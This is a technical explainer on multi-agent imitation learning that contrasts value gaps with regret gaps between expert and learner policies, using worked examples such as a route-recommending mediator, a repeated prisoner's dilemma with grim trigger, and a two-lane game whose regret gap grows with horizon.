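# Equal value and equal regret in learned policies for games with several agents

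## What do value and regret measure when several agents share an environment?

Multi-agent imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on recordings of a group of agents acting well together. It suits problems such as driving or traffic-light control, where engineers can collect examples of good behaviour more easily than write down what every participant wants. The policy that produced the recordings is called the expert, and the trained policy is called the learner.

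Researchers compare a learned policy with an expert's on value or regret. Value is an agent's expected total reward when every agent follows the policy. Regret is the most any agent can gain by deviating from the policy while the others follow it. A learned policy can match the expert's policy in value and still leave some agent with far more to gain by deviating than under the expert's.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the difference between value and regret with a navigation service that recommends a route to each user. Suppose the developers train a new version of the service, the learner, on the logs of the old version, the expert. Obedient users drive wherever the service sends them, so only the quality of the recommended trips matters to them. Strategic users decide whether to follow the recommendation. A busy driver sent the long way round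 may take the short way instead, depending on how good that trip would be for her.

The model in *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (2024) allows for users who drop a recommendation when they find a better alternative. An outside observer can't easily know which route a driver considers better. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) cites a web survey in which the factor drivers considered most was whether a route was the fastest. Yet 49.1 per cent picked the fuel-efficient route when a prototype navigation screen offered them a choice for the trip home.

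### The Markov game and the value of a policy

The standard model for such situations is the Markov game. Play starts in a state, such as the positions of all cars and the traffic on each road, and lasts for H steps, called the horizon. At each step, every agent picks an action, here the next road to take, and the list of everyone's actions is the joint action. The state and joint action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward each agent receives. Each agent i has its own reward function r_i, so one joint action may help one driver and delay another. Tang and colleagues scale these rewards to lie between −1 and 1. With a single agent, the Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

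A policy σ assigns to each state a probability distribution over joint actions. The navigation service draws a joint action from σ at each step and tells each driver only their own action. A policy used this way is a mediator. It gives each agent a private recommendation, which the agent may or may not follow. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, give the traffic light as an example. It shows one driver green when the other sees red, so the drivers coordinate without speaking to each other.

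In a toy version with invented rewards, two drivers set out at the same time, and each can take a bridge or a ring road. A driver alone on the bridge gets a reward of 1. The ring road gives a reward of 0.4 whatever the other driver does. If both take the bridge, it jams and each gets 0. The game has one state and one step, so H = 1. The old version of the service tosses a fair coin each morning to decide which driver gets the bridge, and sends the other to the ring road.

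The value J_i(σ) is agent i's expected total reward over the H steps when all agents follow σ. Under the coin toss, each driver earns 1 on half of the mornings and 0.4 on the other half, so each driver's value is 0.7.

There is another way to compute the same number, and much of the theory rests on it. For each step h, let ρ_h(s, a) be the probability that the group is in state s and takes joint action a at that step. Agent i's expected reward at step h is then the sum of ρ_h(s, a) · r_i(s, a) over all combinations of s and a. Let ρ be the average of the ρ_h over the H steps. This average is the occupancy measure of the policy: how often each combination of state and joint action occurs. Adding up the steps gives

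J_i(σ) = H · Σ ρ(s, a) · r_i(s, a)

The policy enters this formula only through ρ, and the agent's preferences enter only through r_i. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value for every agent under any reward functions. Conversely, policies that have the same value under every reward function must have the same occupancy measure, because a reward function that equals 1 for one combination of state and joint action and 0 elsewhere makes the value H times the occupancy of that combination. Equal value under one particular reward function is a much weaker condition. For example, a driver may find a fast toll road and a slow free road equally good, so two routing services can have the same value for her even though they send her along different roads.

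Some papers let the game run forever and discount later rewards. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026), for example, weights the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ below 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) then replaces H, and the argument about occupancy still holds.

### Deviation, regret and equilibrium

A deviation for agent i is a map φ_i from S × A_i to A_i, where S is the set of states and A_i is the agent's set of actions. It takes the current state and the action the mediator recommends to agent i, and returns the action the agent plays. Each driver in the toy game has four deviations: obey, always take the bridge, always take the ring road, and do the opposite of what the service recommends. A driver never sees the other driver's recommendation, but she may infer something about it from her own. Everyone else keeps obeying, even in traffic conditions that arise only because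 she left her recommended route.

Write J_i(σ, φ_i) for agent i's value when i deviates by φ_i and everyone else follows σ. The regret of the policy is

R(σ) = max over i, max over φ_i of [ J_i(σ, φ_i) − J_i(σ) ]

The outer maximum is taken over agents, so regret is large if even one driver in a million could gain a lot by deviating. Regret is never negative, because following the recommendations counts as one of the possible deviations and its gain is zero.

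Under the coin toss, the regret is zero. A driver who is told "ring road" knows that the other driver is on the bridge, and would drop from 0.4 to 0 by joining him. A driver who is told "bridge" would drop from 1 to 0.4 by switching to the ring road. If a cautious new version of the service sends both drivers round the ring road every day, each earns 0.4 but could earn 1 by taking the empty bridge, so the regret is 0.6.

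A policy with zero regret is a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) applies the same idea to traffic, calling a private recommendation "obedient" if following it gives the smallest expected travel time, given what the recommendation reveals. The paper also lists conditions that made participants in earlier laboratory games follow recommendations, including trust that the opponent would follow too. The definition of regret assumes that the other agents follow their recommendations.

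A Nash equilibrium is a policy with zero regret in which the agents choose independently. The toy game has a symmetric one, in which each driver takes the bridge with probability 0.6. Each driver then finds the bridge free 40 per cent of the time, so both roads have an average value of 0.4 and neither driver gains by switching. With the mediator's coin toss, each driver gets 0.7 on average, which is 0.3 more than in this equilibrium.

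Regret is also easier to check when agents choose independently. One driver's recommendation then gives her no information about the others, so she loses nothing by ignoring it, and it is enough to consider deviations that do not depend on it. For correlated equilibrium the recommendation is informative, so the full set of maps must be considered, and that set is usually far too large to search. Waugh and colleagues therefore also consider the much smaller set of deviations that replace one action with one other. They prove that in one-shot games the full regret is at most A times the regret against these replacements, where A is the largest number of actions available to any player.

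For policies with independent choices, the literature mostly uses the term Nash gap, but defines it in more than one way. *Matching Multiple Experts* defines it as the largest gain that any one player can make. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies two-player zero-sum games, where one player's reward is the other's loss. It defines the gap as the first player's value when she responds as well as possible to the second, minus her value when the second responds as well as possible to her. This difference is the sum of the two players' gains, which one can see by adding and subtracting her value under the actual pair of policies. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) uses the largest gain and gives the sum as an alternative in a footnote.

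Each of the two versions is zero exactly when the other is. For two players, the sum lies between the larger gain and twice the larger gain, as *Projected Variational Quantum Extragradient for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) notes. If a Nash gap of 0.2 is a sum, the larger gain is therefore between 0.1 and 0.2. The word "exploitability" also has more than one definition. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) defines it as the sum of the gains divided by the number of players, while *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the maximum gain.

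All of these measures assume that the other agents' policies stay fixed. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi therefore call regret "oblivious". A shortcut, for example, may save a driver time only until other drivers notice that the traffic has moved and adjust their routes. The three researchers still find regret useful because it bounds what a player can gain against opponents who do not adapt, and because it suits a learner that will be the starting point for further training towards a Nash equilibrium.

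Regret also has an older meaning, from the theory of online learning. There, a program changes its policy over many rounds, and its regret is the total it lost compared with the best alternative. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses regret in this sense, totalled over K learning episodes. Its proof bounds the total by summing what an agent could have gained in each episode by deviating from the policy then in use. This total does not measure the regret of any single policy, including the last. Tang and colleagues use the word in both senses. Their algorithms use "no-regret" optimisation, whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice, to lower the regret of one finished policy.

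In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns that agents that learn by no-regret play against one another reach only coarse correlated equilibria, though the literature often says they reach the stricter correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating if it must decide to do so before seeing its recommended action.

### The value gap and the regret gap

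With σ_E for the expert and σ for the learner, Tang and colleagues define the two gaps as follows:

value gap = max over i of [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ]

regret gap = R(σ) − R(σ_E)

The two formulas subtract in opposite orders because higher value is better and higher regret is worse. A positive gap in either one therefore means that the learner does worse than the expert by that measure. For the coin-tossing expert and the cautious learner, the value gap is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and the regret gap is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Two policies are value equivalent when their value gap is zero and regret equivalent when their regret gap is zero.

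Both gaps can be negative, so neither is a distance. The value gap is negative when the learner serves every driver better than the expert did, and the regret gap is negative when the largest incentive to disobey is smaller under the learner than under the expert. Because the value gap is the maximum loss across agents, gains don't affect it once anyone loses. For example, a service that always gives the bridge to the first driver raises her value from 0.7 to 1 and lowers the second driver's from 0.7 to 0.4, so its value gap is 0.3. Under one reward function, a value gap of zero means only that nobody loses and at least one agent breaks even. If the gap is zero under all reward functions, every agent gets the same value from the learner as from the expert, because a learner that earned more than the expert under some reward function would earn less under the same function with every sign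 reversed.

The regret gap measures a learner's regret relative to the expert's, and the expert need not be in equilibrium. Suppose the old service tossed its coin on only half of the mornings, chosen at random, and sent both drivers by the ring road on the rest. A driver who hears "ring road" and takes the bridge anyway gains 0.6 on the half of mornings when the bridge is empty and loses 0.4 on the quarter when the other driver is on it. Her average gain is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. No other deviation does better, so the expert's regret is 0.2. A learner with regret 0.2 now achieves regret equivalence, although its drivers still have reason to disobey. The cautious learner's regret gap falls from 0.6 to 0.4 even though the learner has not changed.

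Tang and colleagues take regret equivalence in the routing case to mean that no driver has more incentive to take another route than before. The formula guarantees slightly less. Each of its two terms is a maximum over agents, and the driver with the largest incentive may differ between the old service and the new one. One driver's incentive can therefore rise, as long as it does not exceed the largest incentive any driver had under the old service.

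Tang and colleagues prove that equal value and equal regret are equivalent when there is only one agent. Let J* be the best value the agent can reach. The best deviation reaches J* from any starting policy, so the learner's regret is J* − J(σ) and the expert's is J* − J(σ_E). The difference between them is J(σ_E) − J(σ), which is the value gap. When several agents share the environment, the value a driver can reach by deviating depends on what the mediator recommends to the others, so J* no longer cancels.

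### Two ways to imitate

Behavioural cloning applies supervised learning to the recordings, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. When the states are few enough to list, the learner can find its policy by counting. In Freihaut and colleagues' version, it plays action a in state s with probability N(s, a)/N(s), the share of visits to s on which the expert played a, and picks uniformly at random in states that never occur in the data. For a mediator, the learner has to count joint actions. If the developers cloned each driver separately from the coin-toss logs, each would independently take the bridge on half of the mornings, so they would jam it on a quarter of mornings and the value would be 0.45 instead of 0.7.

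Tang and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as a game between two players. One picks the reward function under which the learner falls furthest behind the expert, and the other retrains the learner to do well under that function. The method needs access to the environment or a simulator because the learner has to try out its policy during training. Both methods aim to reduce the value gap.

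### Where the terms come from

The term "value equivalence" comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), who applied it in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* to models of an environment, meaning estimates of its rewards and transition probabilities. A program that plans with a model scores each state by the immediate reward plus the discounted score of the next state, a step called the Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent, relative to a set of policies and a set of scoring functions, if they yield the same updates for all of them. Grimm and colleagues show that as the two sets grow, the class of equivalent models shrinks until only a perfect model remains. Tang and colleagues applied the term to policies, where equivalence also depends on a set, in this case the reward functions under which the values have to agree.

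The regret gap dates back to Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), who proposed regret as the standard for imitating several players and extended the work in a 2013 version. They studied one-shot games, in which every player acts once, and also used the example of drivers choosing among shared roads. An observer can measure travel time, distance and the number of intersections, but not how a driver weighs them. Waugh and colleagues therefore required that the learner's regret not exceed the expert's under any weighting. Under this condition, which they call strong rationality, the learner's play is an equilibrium whenever the expert's is. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) credits them with the first use of the Nash gap as an objective for imitation in one-shot games, and Tang and colleagues with the first in games of several steps with any number of players.

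Tang and colleagues write that Fu and co-authors briefly considered the regret gap in Markov games in 2021 but did not explore its properties or offer an algorithm to reduce it. Tang and colleagues compare the value gap and the regret gap in that setting. Unlike in a one-shot game, which ends once the players have acted, a deviation in a Markov game leads to later states, so the regret gap can depend on recommendations that the expert never had occasion to make.

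## How can two policies earn the same and differ in what a deviating agent can gain?

A recommendation that the expert never had occasion to make can still keep agents from deviating, because they may obey only to avoid what would happen if they didn't. If the learner's policy recommends something different in that situation, agents who obey earn the same, but an agent who deviates can expect a different payoff. The following original example applies the definitions of value and regret to the prisoner's dilemma.

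### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In any single round, an agent gets more by defecting, whether the other agent cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Yet both agents get more when both cooperate than when both defect.

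The agents play repeated rounds with no fixed end. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each round counts for 90 per cent of the one before, and a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) explain in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that experimenters usually create such incentives by ending the game at random. After each round, the game continues with a known probability, which takes the place of γ. If that probability is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the totals below are then the rewards an agent can expect to collect in a game.

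The game has two states. It starts in "clean" and moves permanently to "broken" the first time either agent defects. The state only records whether anyone has defected, so the same actions bring the same rewards in both.

The expert is a mediator that recommends that both agents cooperate in the clean state and defect in the broken state. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger" because a single defection ends cooperation forever. The learner recommends that both agents cooperate in either state.

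Under both the expert and the learner, if both agents obey, they cooperate in every round. The game therefore stays in the clean state, and each agent gets 3 per round, or 30 in total. The two policies also produce the same recordings.

Suppose one agent defects in every round while her partner keeps obeying. Under the expert, she gets 5 in the first round. From the second round on, the mediator recommends defection to her partner, so she gets 1 per round. Her total is 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, which is 16 less than she would have earned by obeying. Under the learner, the mediator keeps recommending cooperation to her partner however often she defects, so she gets 5 per round and 50 in total, which is 20 more than by obeying.

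Regret is the gain from the best deviation, so we must check the other deviations too. Under the expert, an agent who cooperates in clean never sees broken and earns 30. An agent who defects in clean gets 5 once and then at most 1 per round, because her partner defects from then on. No deviation beats 30, so the expert's regret is 0. Under the learner, a deviating agent can earn 50, the most anyone can earn in this game, so the regret is 50 − 30 = 20.

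| | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation in clean | cooperate | cooperate |
| Recommendation in broken | defect | cooperate |
| Total for each agent if both obey | 30 | 30 |
| Total for an agent who always defects | 14 | 50 |
| Total for her obedient partner | 9 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 | 20 |

The value gap is 0 and the regret gap is 20. The size of the regret gap depends on the rewards, but the value gap would be 0 under any reward function because the two policies have the same occupancy measure, with all its weight on joint cooperation in the clean state.

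An agent who obeys the learner earns 30 if the other agent also obeys, but 0 if the other agent always defects. If he followed the expert instead, he would respond to the same defector by defecting from the second round on, and would earn 9. If both agents notice the learner's weakness and always defect, each earns 10, which is 20 less than if both had obeyed. Regret does not capture this loss, because it measures what one agent gains by deviating while the partner keeps obeying, which here is 20.

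### When the threat works

The expert's threat deters an agent only if she cares enough about later rounds. For a general discount factor γ, obeying earns 3/(1 − γ), and constant defection against the expert earns 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Obeying is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ = 5 − 4γ

γ ≥ 1/2

Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of course notes, has the same threshold with different payoffs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 3 and 0 when one player defects, and 1 each for mutual defection. In both games, the threshold is the gain from a first defection divided by the drop in a defector's reward once the partner defects too. This is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2 here and (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2 in the course notes.

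If γ is below 1/2, the expert is no longer in equilibrium, but the learner still has more regret than the expert. With γ = 0.4, obeying earns 5, while constant defection earns about 5.67 against the expert and 8.33 against the learner. The regret is therefore about 0.67 for the expert and 3.33 for the learner, a gap of about 2.67. Even a threat too weak to deter an agent reduces what she gains by defecting. The gap closes only at γ = 0, when nothing after the first round counts.

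The game's shared memory is deliberate. In the first version of grim trigger in Northwestern University's notes, each player reacts only to the other's defections. A player who defected against a cooperator would therefore return to cooperating in the next round, just as the other player began to punish her. In the notes' corrected version, both players switch to defection as soon as either one defects, as they do here in the state "broken". Neither agent then gains by abandoning the punishment once it has begun, which game theorists require of a credible threat.

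People seem to respond to the prospect of future rounds, though they need practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects and estimated how often people cooperate in the first round of a game in which defection is somewhat less tempting than here. In a subject's first game, raising the probability of another round from 0.105 to 0.895 raises estimated cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent. By the fifteenth game, the same change raises it from 20 to 81 per cent. They also found that many people defect even where cooperation is an equilibrium, so a regret of zero does not guarantee that agents will obey.

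### What the recordings leave open

More recordings would not have helped the learner. Bergerault and colleagues prove that policies with the same occupancy measure visit the same states and agree in all of them. The occupancy of a state and joint action is the frequency of the state multiplied by the probability that the policy picks that joint action there, so dividing the occupancy by the frequency of the state recovers the policy. This works for clean, where the frequency is 1 and the expert always picks joint cooperation, but for broken it means dividing zero by zero. Tang and colleagues similarly note that even infinitely many samples of obedient play may give a learner no information about states that only a deviation leads to.

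A learner that happened to guess "defect" in broken would have reproduced the expert exactly and had no regret gap. There are also cases in between. Suppose that in broken the learner has each agent cooperate with probability q, independently of the other. A constant defector then gets 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q per round on average. Her total is

5 + 9 × (1 + 4q) = 14 + 36q

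Constant defection earns more than 30 only if q is above 4/9. The regret is 36q − 16 above that threshold and 0 otherwise. Behavioural cloning by counting, which picks actions uniformly in states without data, has q = 1/2, so constant defection earns 32 and the regret is 2. A learner can fit the recordings perfectly with any q from 0 to 1, so its regret can be anywhere from 0 to 20.

So the learner did not have to copy the expert exactly to match its regret. It only had to make a defector do badly enough in the broken state. But calculating the 4/9 figure requires knowing the payoffs, and imitation learning is attractive mainly when nobody has specified them.

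The recordings are not even enough to tell whether the expert was in equilibrium. If the old mediator had recommended cooperation in both states, it would have produced the same data with a regret of 20. A learner that guessed "defect" in the broken state would then have had a regret gap of −20, so the agents would have had less reason to disobey the learner than to disobey the mediator it was meant to imitate.

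A human observer might well have guessed the expert's rule. In the experiments of *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, subjects looked at histories of prisoner's dilemma games and built simple models of the strategy behind them. When several strategies fitted a history equally well, the subjects tended to infer one that punishes defection. A program trained only on the recordings has no such bias unless its designers add one. The rule "always cooperate" fits every recorded round and is simpler than the expert's rule.

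Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had subjects state their strategies and found that three simple ones made up the majority: always defect, grim trigger, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move. Two players who both use grim trigger leave the same record as two who both use tit-for-tat, since nobody defects first. Statistical methods still recovered strategies fairly well from the subjects' round-by-round choices. Some subjects chose to defect, so the choices would have included reactions to defection, which a perfectly cooperative expert's record does not contain.

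### The three parts of a deviating agent's gain

Tang and colleagues use a short calculation to show where a learner's extra regret comes from. They take the gain that agent i makes by deviating from the learner, and add and subtract what she would earn under the expert, both with the deviation and without it:

J_i(σ, φ_i) − J_i(σ) = [ J_i(σ, φ_i) − J_i(σ_E, φ_i) ] + [ J_i(σ_E, φ_i) − J_i(σ_E) ] + [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ]

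The first bracket is the difference between learner and expert when the agent makes the same deviation under both. The middle bracket is what she would gain by deviating from the expert. The last bracket is the ordinary difference in value when everyone obeys. For constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the brackets are 50 − 14 = 36, 14 − 30 = −16 and 30 − 30 = 0:

20 = 36 − 16 + 0

Training on the recordings controls only the last bracket. The middle bracket does not contain the learner's policy, so training cannot change it. If the expert is in equilibrium, the middle bracket is zero or negative for every deviation.

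The first bracket depends on what the learner's policy recommends after a deviation. The 36 arises entirely in broken. In the first round, the defector gets 5 under either policy. From the second round on, she gets 5 per round under the learner and 1 under the expert, a difference of 4, and those rounds have a combined weight of 9. With the same discounting, a constant defector spends 10 per cent of the game in clean and 90 per cent in broken. Behavioural cloning measures its error only on the recordings, which are all in clean, and that error is zero.

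A simulator alone does not solve the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning lets the learner try out its policy during training, but as long as both simulated agents obey, the game stays in the clean state. No reward function can then separate the learner from the expert, because their occupancy measures are equal. The designers could make a simulated agent defect on purpose so that the game would reach the broken state, but the learner would still have no expert recommendation to imitate there.

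The split into three parts works for any deviation. For example, an agent might defect once and then follow the recommendations again. Under the learner, she gets 5 and then returns to mutual cooperation, for a total of 5 + 27 = 32. Under the expert, she gets 5 and then joins in the mutual defection, for a total of 14. The three parts are 18, −16 and 0, which add up to a gain of 2. Regret is the largest gain from any deviation, which here is 20.

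The middle bracket can never exceed the expert's regret, so the regret gap is at most the largest value of the first bracket plus the value gap. A learner that behaves like the expert both in ordinary play and after every possible deviation therefore has a small regret gap. The reverse need not hold. In the prisoner's dilemma, a constant defector would lose 16 under the expert, so the learner can give her up to 16 more than the expert would before she gains by deviating. If the learner cooperates in broken with probability q, the first bracket is 36q, which reaches 16 at q = 4/9, so the learner still has no regret for any q up to 4/9.

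### Why a single agent does not have this problem

With only one agent, the best achievable value J* cancels, as Tang and colleagues prove, and the regret gap equals the value gap:

R(σ) − R(σ_E) = (J* − J(σ)) − (J* − J(σ_E)) = J(σ_E) − J(σ)

When there is only one agent, it can choose any action in any state, so deviating means switching to another policy. The optimal value J* therefore depends only on the environment.

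With several agents, the other agents are part of what each one has to deal with. Bergerault and colleagues define an agent's best response as the best policy in the decision problem that the others' policies create for her. Replacing the expert with the learner changes the others' policies, and with them the problem she faces. Write B_i(σ) for the most that agent i can earn when everyone else follows σ. The change in her own largest gain from deviating is then

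[ B_i(σ) − B_i(σ_E) ] + [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ]

The single-agent proof requires the first bracket to be zero, but it is not zero in the prisoner's dilemma. The most an agent can earn is 30 when her partner follows the expert and 50 when he follows the learner. The second bracket is zero, so the whole difference of 20 comes from the change in the most she can earn.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a single-agent problem if a machine with a fixed program replaces the partner. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, subjects in Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment played for money against a pre-programmed strategy. If the program is grim trigger, the most the remaining agent can earn is 30, whatever a mediator recommends to her. A learner that tells her to cooperate in broken therefore has a regret of 30 − 30 = 0, the same as the expert. Its mistake adds no regret because she enters broken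 only by ignoring the mediator, and she can ignore it there too. When the partner also follows the learner's recommendations, she can still ignore her own, but he keeps cooperating while she defects.

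## How large can the loss be when visible behaviour is copied perfectly?

A learner that copies everything in the recordings can still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game. Tang and colleagues constructed a game of H steps in which the value gap is zero under every reward function and the regret gap is H − 2. No regret gap can grow faster than in proportion to H, because if rewards lie between −1 and 1, an agent's total lies between −H and H, and no deviation can gain more than 2H.

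### A game with two lanes

Two agents each choose among three actions, a1, a2 and a3. The joint action a2a1 means that agent 1 plays a2 and agent 2 plays a1. The game starts in state s0 and then runs along one of two lanes, moving one state further at every step. The upper lane consists of the odd-numbered states s1, s3, s5 and so on, and the lower lane of the even-numbered states s2, s4, s6 and so on. Both agents receive the same reward, which depends only on the state. The reward is 1 in every upper-lane state from s3 onwards and 0 in all other states, including s1.

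The agents' actions matter only in s0 and s1. In s0, the joint action a2a1 leads to s1, the entrance to the upper lane. In s1, a2a1 leads to s3, and from there the agents stay in the upper lane until the game ends. Every other joint action in s0 or s1 leads to the lower lane, which the agents can never leave.

The expert recommends a1a1 in s0 and a3a3 in s1. The learner recommends a1a1 in both. The two policies are the same in all other states. If both agents obey, the game goes from s0 to s2 and down the lower lane under either policy, and each agent earns 0. Because s1 never occurs, the recordings contain nothing about it, and the two policies have the same occupancy measure.

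Suppose agent 1 plays a2 in s0 while agent 2 obeys. The joint action is a2a1, so the game moves to s1 under either policy. The expert mediator then tells agent 2 to play a3. Whatever agent 1 does, the joint action can't be a2a1, so the game drops into the lower lane and agent 1 gains nothing. Agent 2 can't gain by deviating either, because the game reaches s1 only if agent 1 plays a2. The expert's regret is therefore 0.

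If the mediator is the learner, it tells agent 2 to play a1 in s1. Agent 1 plays a2 again, the joint action is a2a1, and the game moves on to s3. With H = 10, the three cases look like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3 to 10 | Total for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both obey the expert or the learner | s0 | s2 | s4, s6, …, s18 | 0 |
| Agent 1 deviates from the expert | s0 | s1 | s4, s6, …, s18 | 0 |
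| Agent 1 deviates from the learner | s0 | s1 | s3, s5, …, s17 | 8 |

The first two steps give no reward on any route, and each of the other H − 2 steps gives at most 1. Agent 1 can therefore get at most H − 2, which is both the learner's regret and the regret gap, so a game of 100 steps has a gap of 98. Tang and colleagues state the result as Ω(H), meaning that the gap grows at least in proportion to H.

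With ten steps the game has 19 states, and the learner agrees with the expert in all of them except s1. At s1 the game either returns to the lower lane or goes on to yield all the rewards, so one wrong recommendation there affects every later step. When a deviating agent's gain is split into three parts, the whole 8 is the difference between what agent 1 earns by deviating from the learner and what it earns by deviating from the expert, and the other two parts are zero.

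The regret gap gets closer to its limit of 2H if the lower lane pays −1 from s4 onwards instead of 0. Obedient agents then end with −8 under either policy. Deviating from the expert still gains nothing, but deviating from the learner raises agent 1's total from −8 to 8. The regret gap is therefore 16, out of a possible 20, while the value gap is still zero.

Tang and colleagues also express the result in terms of equilibrium, calling a policy an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium if its regret is at most ε. If the expert is an exact equilibrium, a learner whose regret gap is at most δ is therefore a δ-approximate equilibrium. A small value gap does not imply this. In the original game with ten steps, the expert is an exact equilibrium and the value gap is zero, but the learner is only an 8-approximate equilibrium, which guarantees nothing because no one can earn more than 8 in the game.

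### A missed opportunity, not an injury

In this game, the deviation behind the regret gap harms neither agent. Both agents receive the same rewards, so when agent 1 deviates from the learner, each gets 8 instead of the 0 they would have earned by obeying. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defection reduced the obedient partner's payoff from 30 to 0.

The learner is arguably the better mediator if we judge only by the agents' rewards. Obedient agents get 0 under either policy, but only under the learner can one agent raise both rewards to 8 by deviating alone. Under the expert, the agents would have to deviate together, with agent 1 playing a2 in both states and agent 2 switching from a3 to a1 in s1. Regret doesn't include this joint deviation because it is computed for one deviating agent at a time. The expert is an equilibrium even though it gives the agents the lowest total reward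 in the game.

A new version of a navigation service would likewise have more regret than the old one if it let a single driver open a route that saved everyone time. Whether the developers should mind depends on why they wanted drivers to obey the service.

Another limitation of the game is that its large regret depends on an unlucky recommendation by the learner in s1. Suppose the learner recommends a1 to agent 2 there with probability q. Agent 1's best deviation is still to play a2 twice, which now succeeds with probability q, so the regret is 8q. With behavioural cloning by counting, agent 2 plays a1 in three of the nine equally likely joint actions, so q is 1/3 and the regret is about 2.7. A learner that recommended only a2 or a3 to agent 2 would have no regret. The theorem proves that a learner can match the expert's occupancy measure and still have a large regret gap, but not every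 learner trained on these recordings will have one.

Freihaut and colleagues point out in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that a learner could also avoid the problem if it knew the game's transitions, because it could steer the agents back to states the recordings cover. In s1, such a learner would know that agent 1 can reach s3 only if agent 2 plays a1, so it could recommend a3 to agent 2 instead. That action returns the game to the lower lane, where the expert's behaviour was recorded.

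### A contest that the expert would win

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-sum game with three states. In the starting state, agent 2 alone decides what happens next. One of its actions leads to a state where both agents get 0, and the other leads to a contest.

The contest is a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The paper's appendix gives these rewards for agent 1, and agent 2 gets the same amounts with the opposite sign:

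| Reward to agent 1 | Agent 2 plays b1 | Agent 2 plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a1 | 1 + Δ | −1 |
| Agent 1 plays a2 | −1 | 1 |

Without the bonus Δ, the contest would be fair. The bonus tilts it slightly towards agent 1. To see by how much, suppose agent 1 plays a1 with probability p. It earns (2 + Δ)p − 1 on average if agent 2 plays b1, and 1 − 2p if agent 2 plays b2. Agent 1 does best to make the two equal, so that agent 2 can't exploit its choice:

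(2 + Δ)p − 1 = 1 − 2p

p = 2/(4 + Δ)

Agent 1 then earns Δ/(4 + Δ) on average, whatever agent 2 does. Freihaut and colleagues consider two versions of the game, and for their bound they use bonuses of 1/4 and 1/2. The contest is then worth 1/17 or 1/9 to agent 1 each time the agents play it. (The main text of the paper puts the value at 1, which does not fit the payoffs in the appendix.)

Agent 2 loses by entering against an expert that plays the contest this way, so it stays out. The recordings therefore show only the starting state and the harmless one. They are identical in both versions of the game and contain no example of how agent 1 plays the contest.

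Freihaut and colleagues call agent 2's entry into the contest an irrational deviation, because agent 2 would regret it against the expert. But the same move may benefit agent 2 against a learner that has had to guess how to play the contest. An observer who considered only deviations that make sense against the expert would not include the contest among the states worth recording.

To make the loss grow with the length of the game, they let the contest repeat for the remaining H − 1 steps. They then state that for any method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, there is a game of this kind in which the expected Nash gap is at least

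(H − 1)/60

The Nash gap here is the sum of both agents' gains. With ten steps the bound is 0.15, far below the 8 of the two-lane game, though it also grows in proportion to H. The constant is small because of how the proof works. The two versions of the contest require slightly different play, so a learner that can't tell them apart must be wrong in at least one. Freihaut and colleagues show that each agent then loses at least 1/120 per step, or 1/60 for the two together.

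The proof measures these losses inside the contest, by comparing an agent's reward with its equilibrium reward there. Agent 2 loses the contest in equilibrium, so its equilibrium reward is lower than the 0 it can get by staying out. A learner can therefore count as exploitable by this measure even if agent 2 would gain nothing by entering.

### The same idea with higher stakes

In the following original example, agent 2 does gain by entering. In the first step, it chooses whether to stay out or enter a ten-step contest. If it stays out, both agents get 0 for the rest of the game. In each step of the contest, agent 1 has a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives it 0.2 whatever agent 2 does. The risky action gives it −1 or +1, and agent 2 chooses which. Agent 2's reward is always the negative of agent 1's.

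The expert has agent 1 play safe throughout the contest. If agent 2 enters, it loses 0.2 per step, or 2 in total, so the expert has it stay out. Agent 1 cannot start the contest alone. Neither agent can gain by deviating, so the expert is a Nash equilibrium, with a value of 0 for both.

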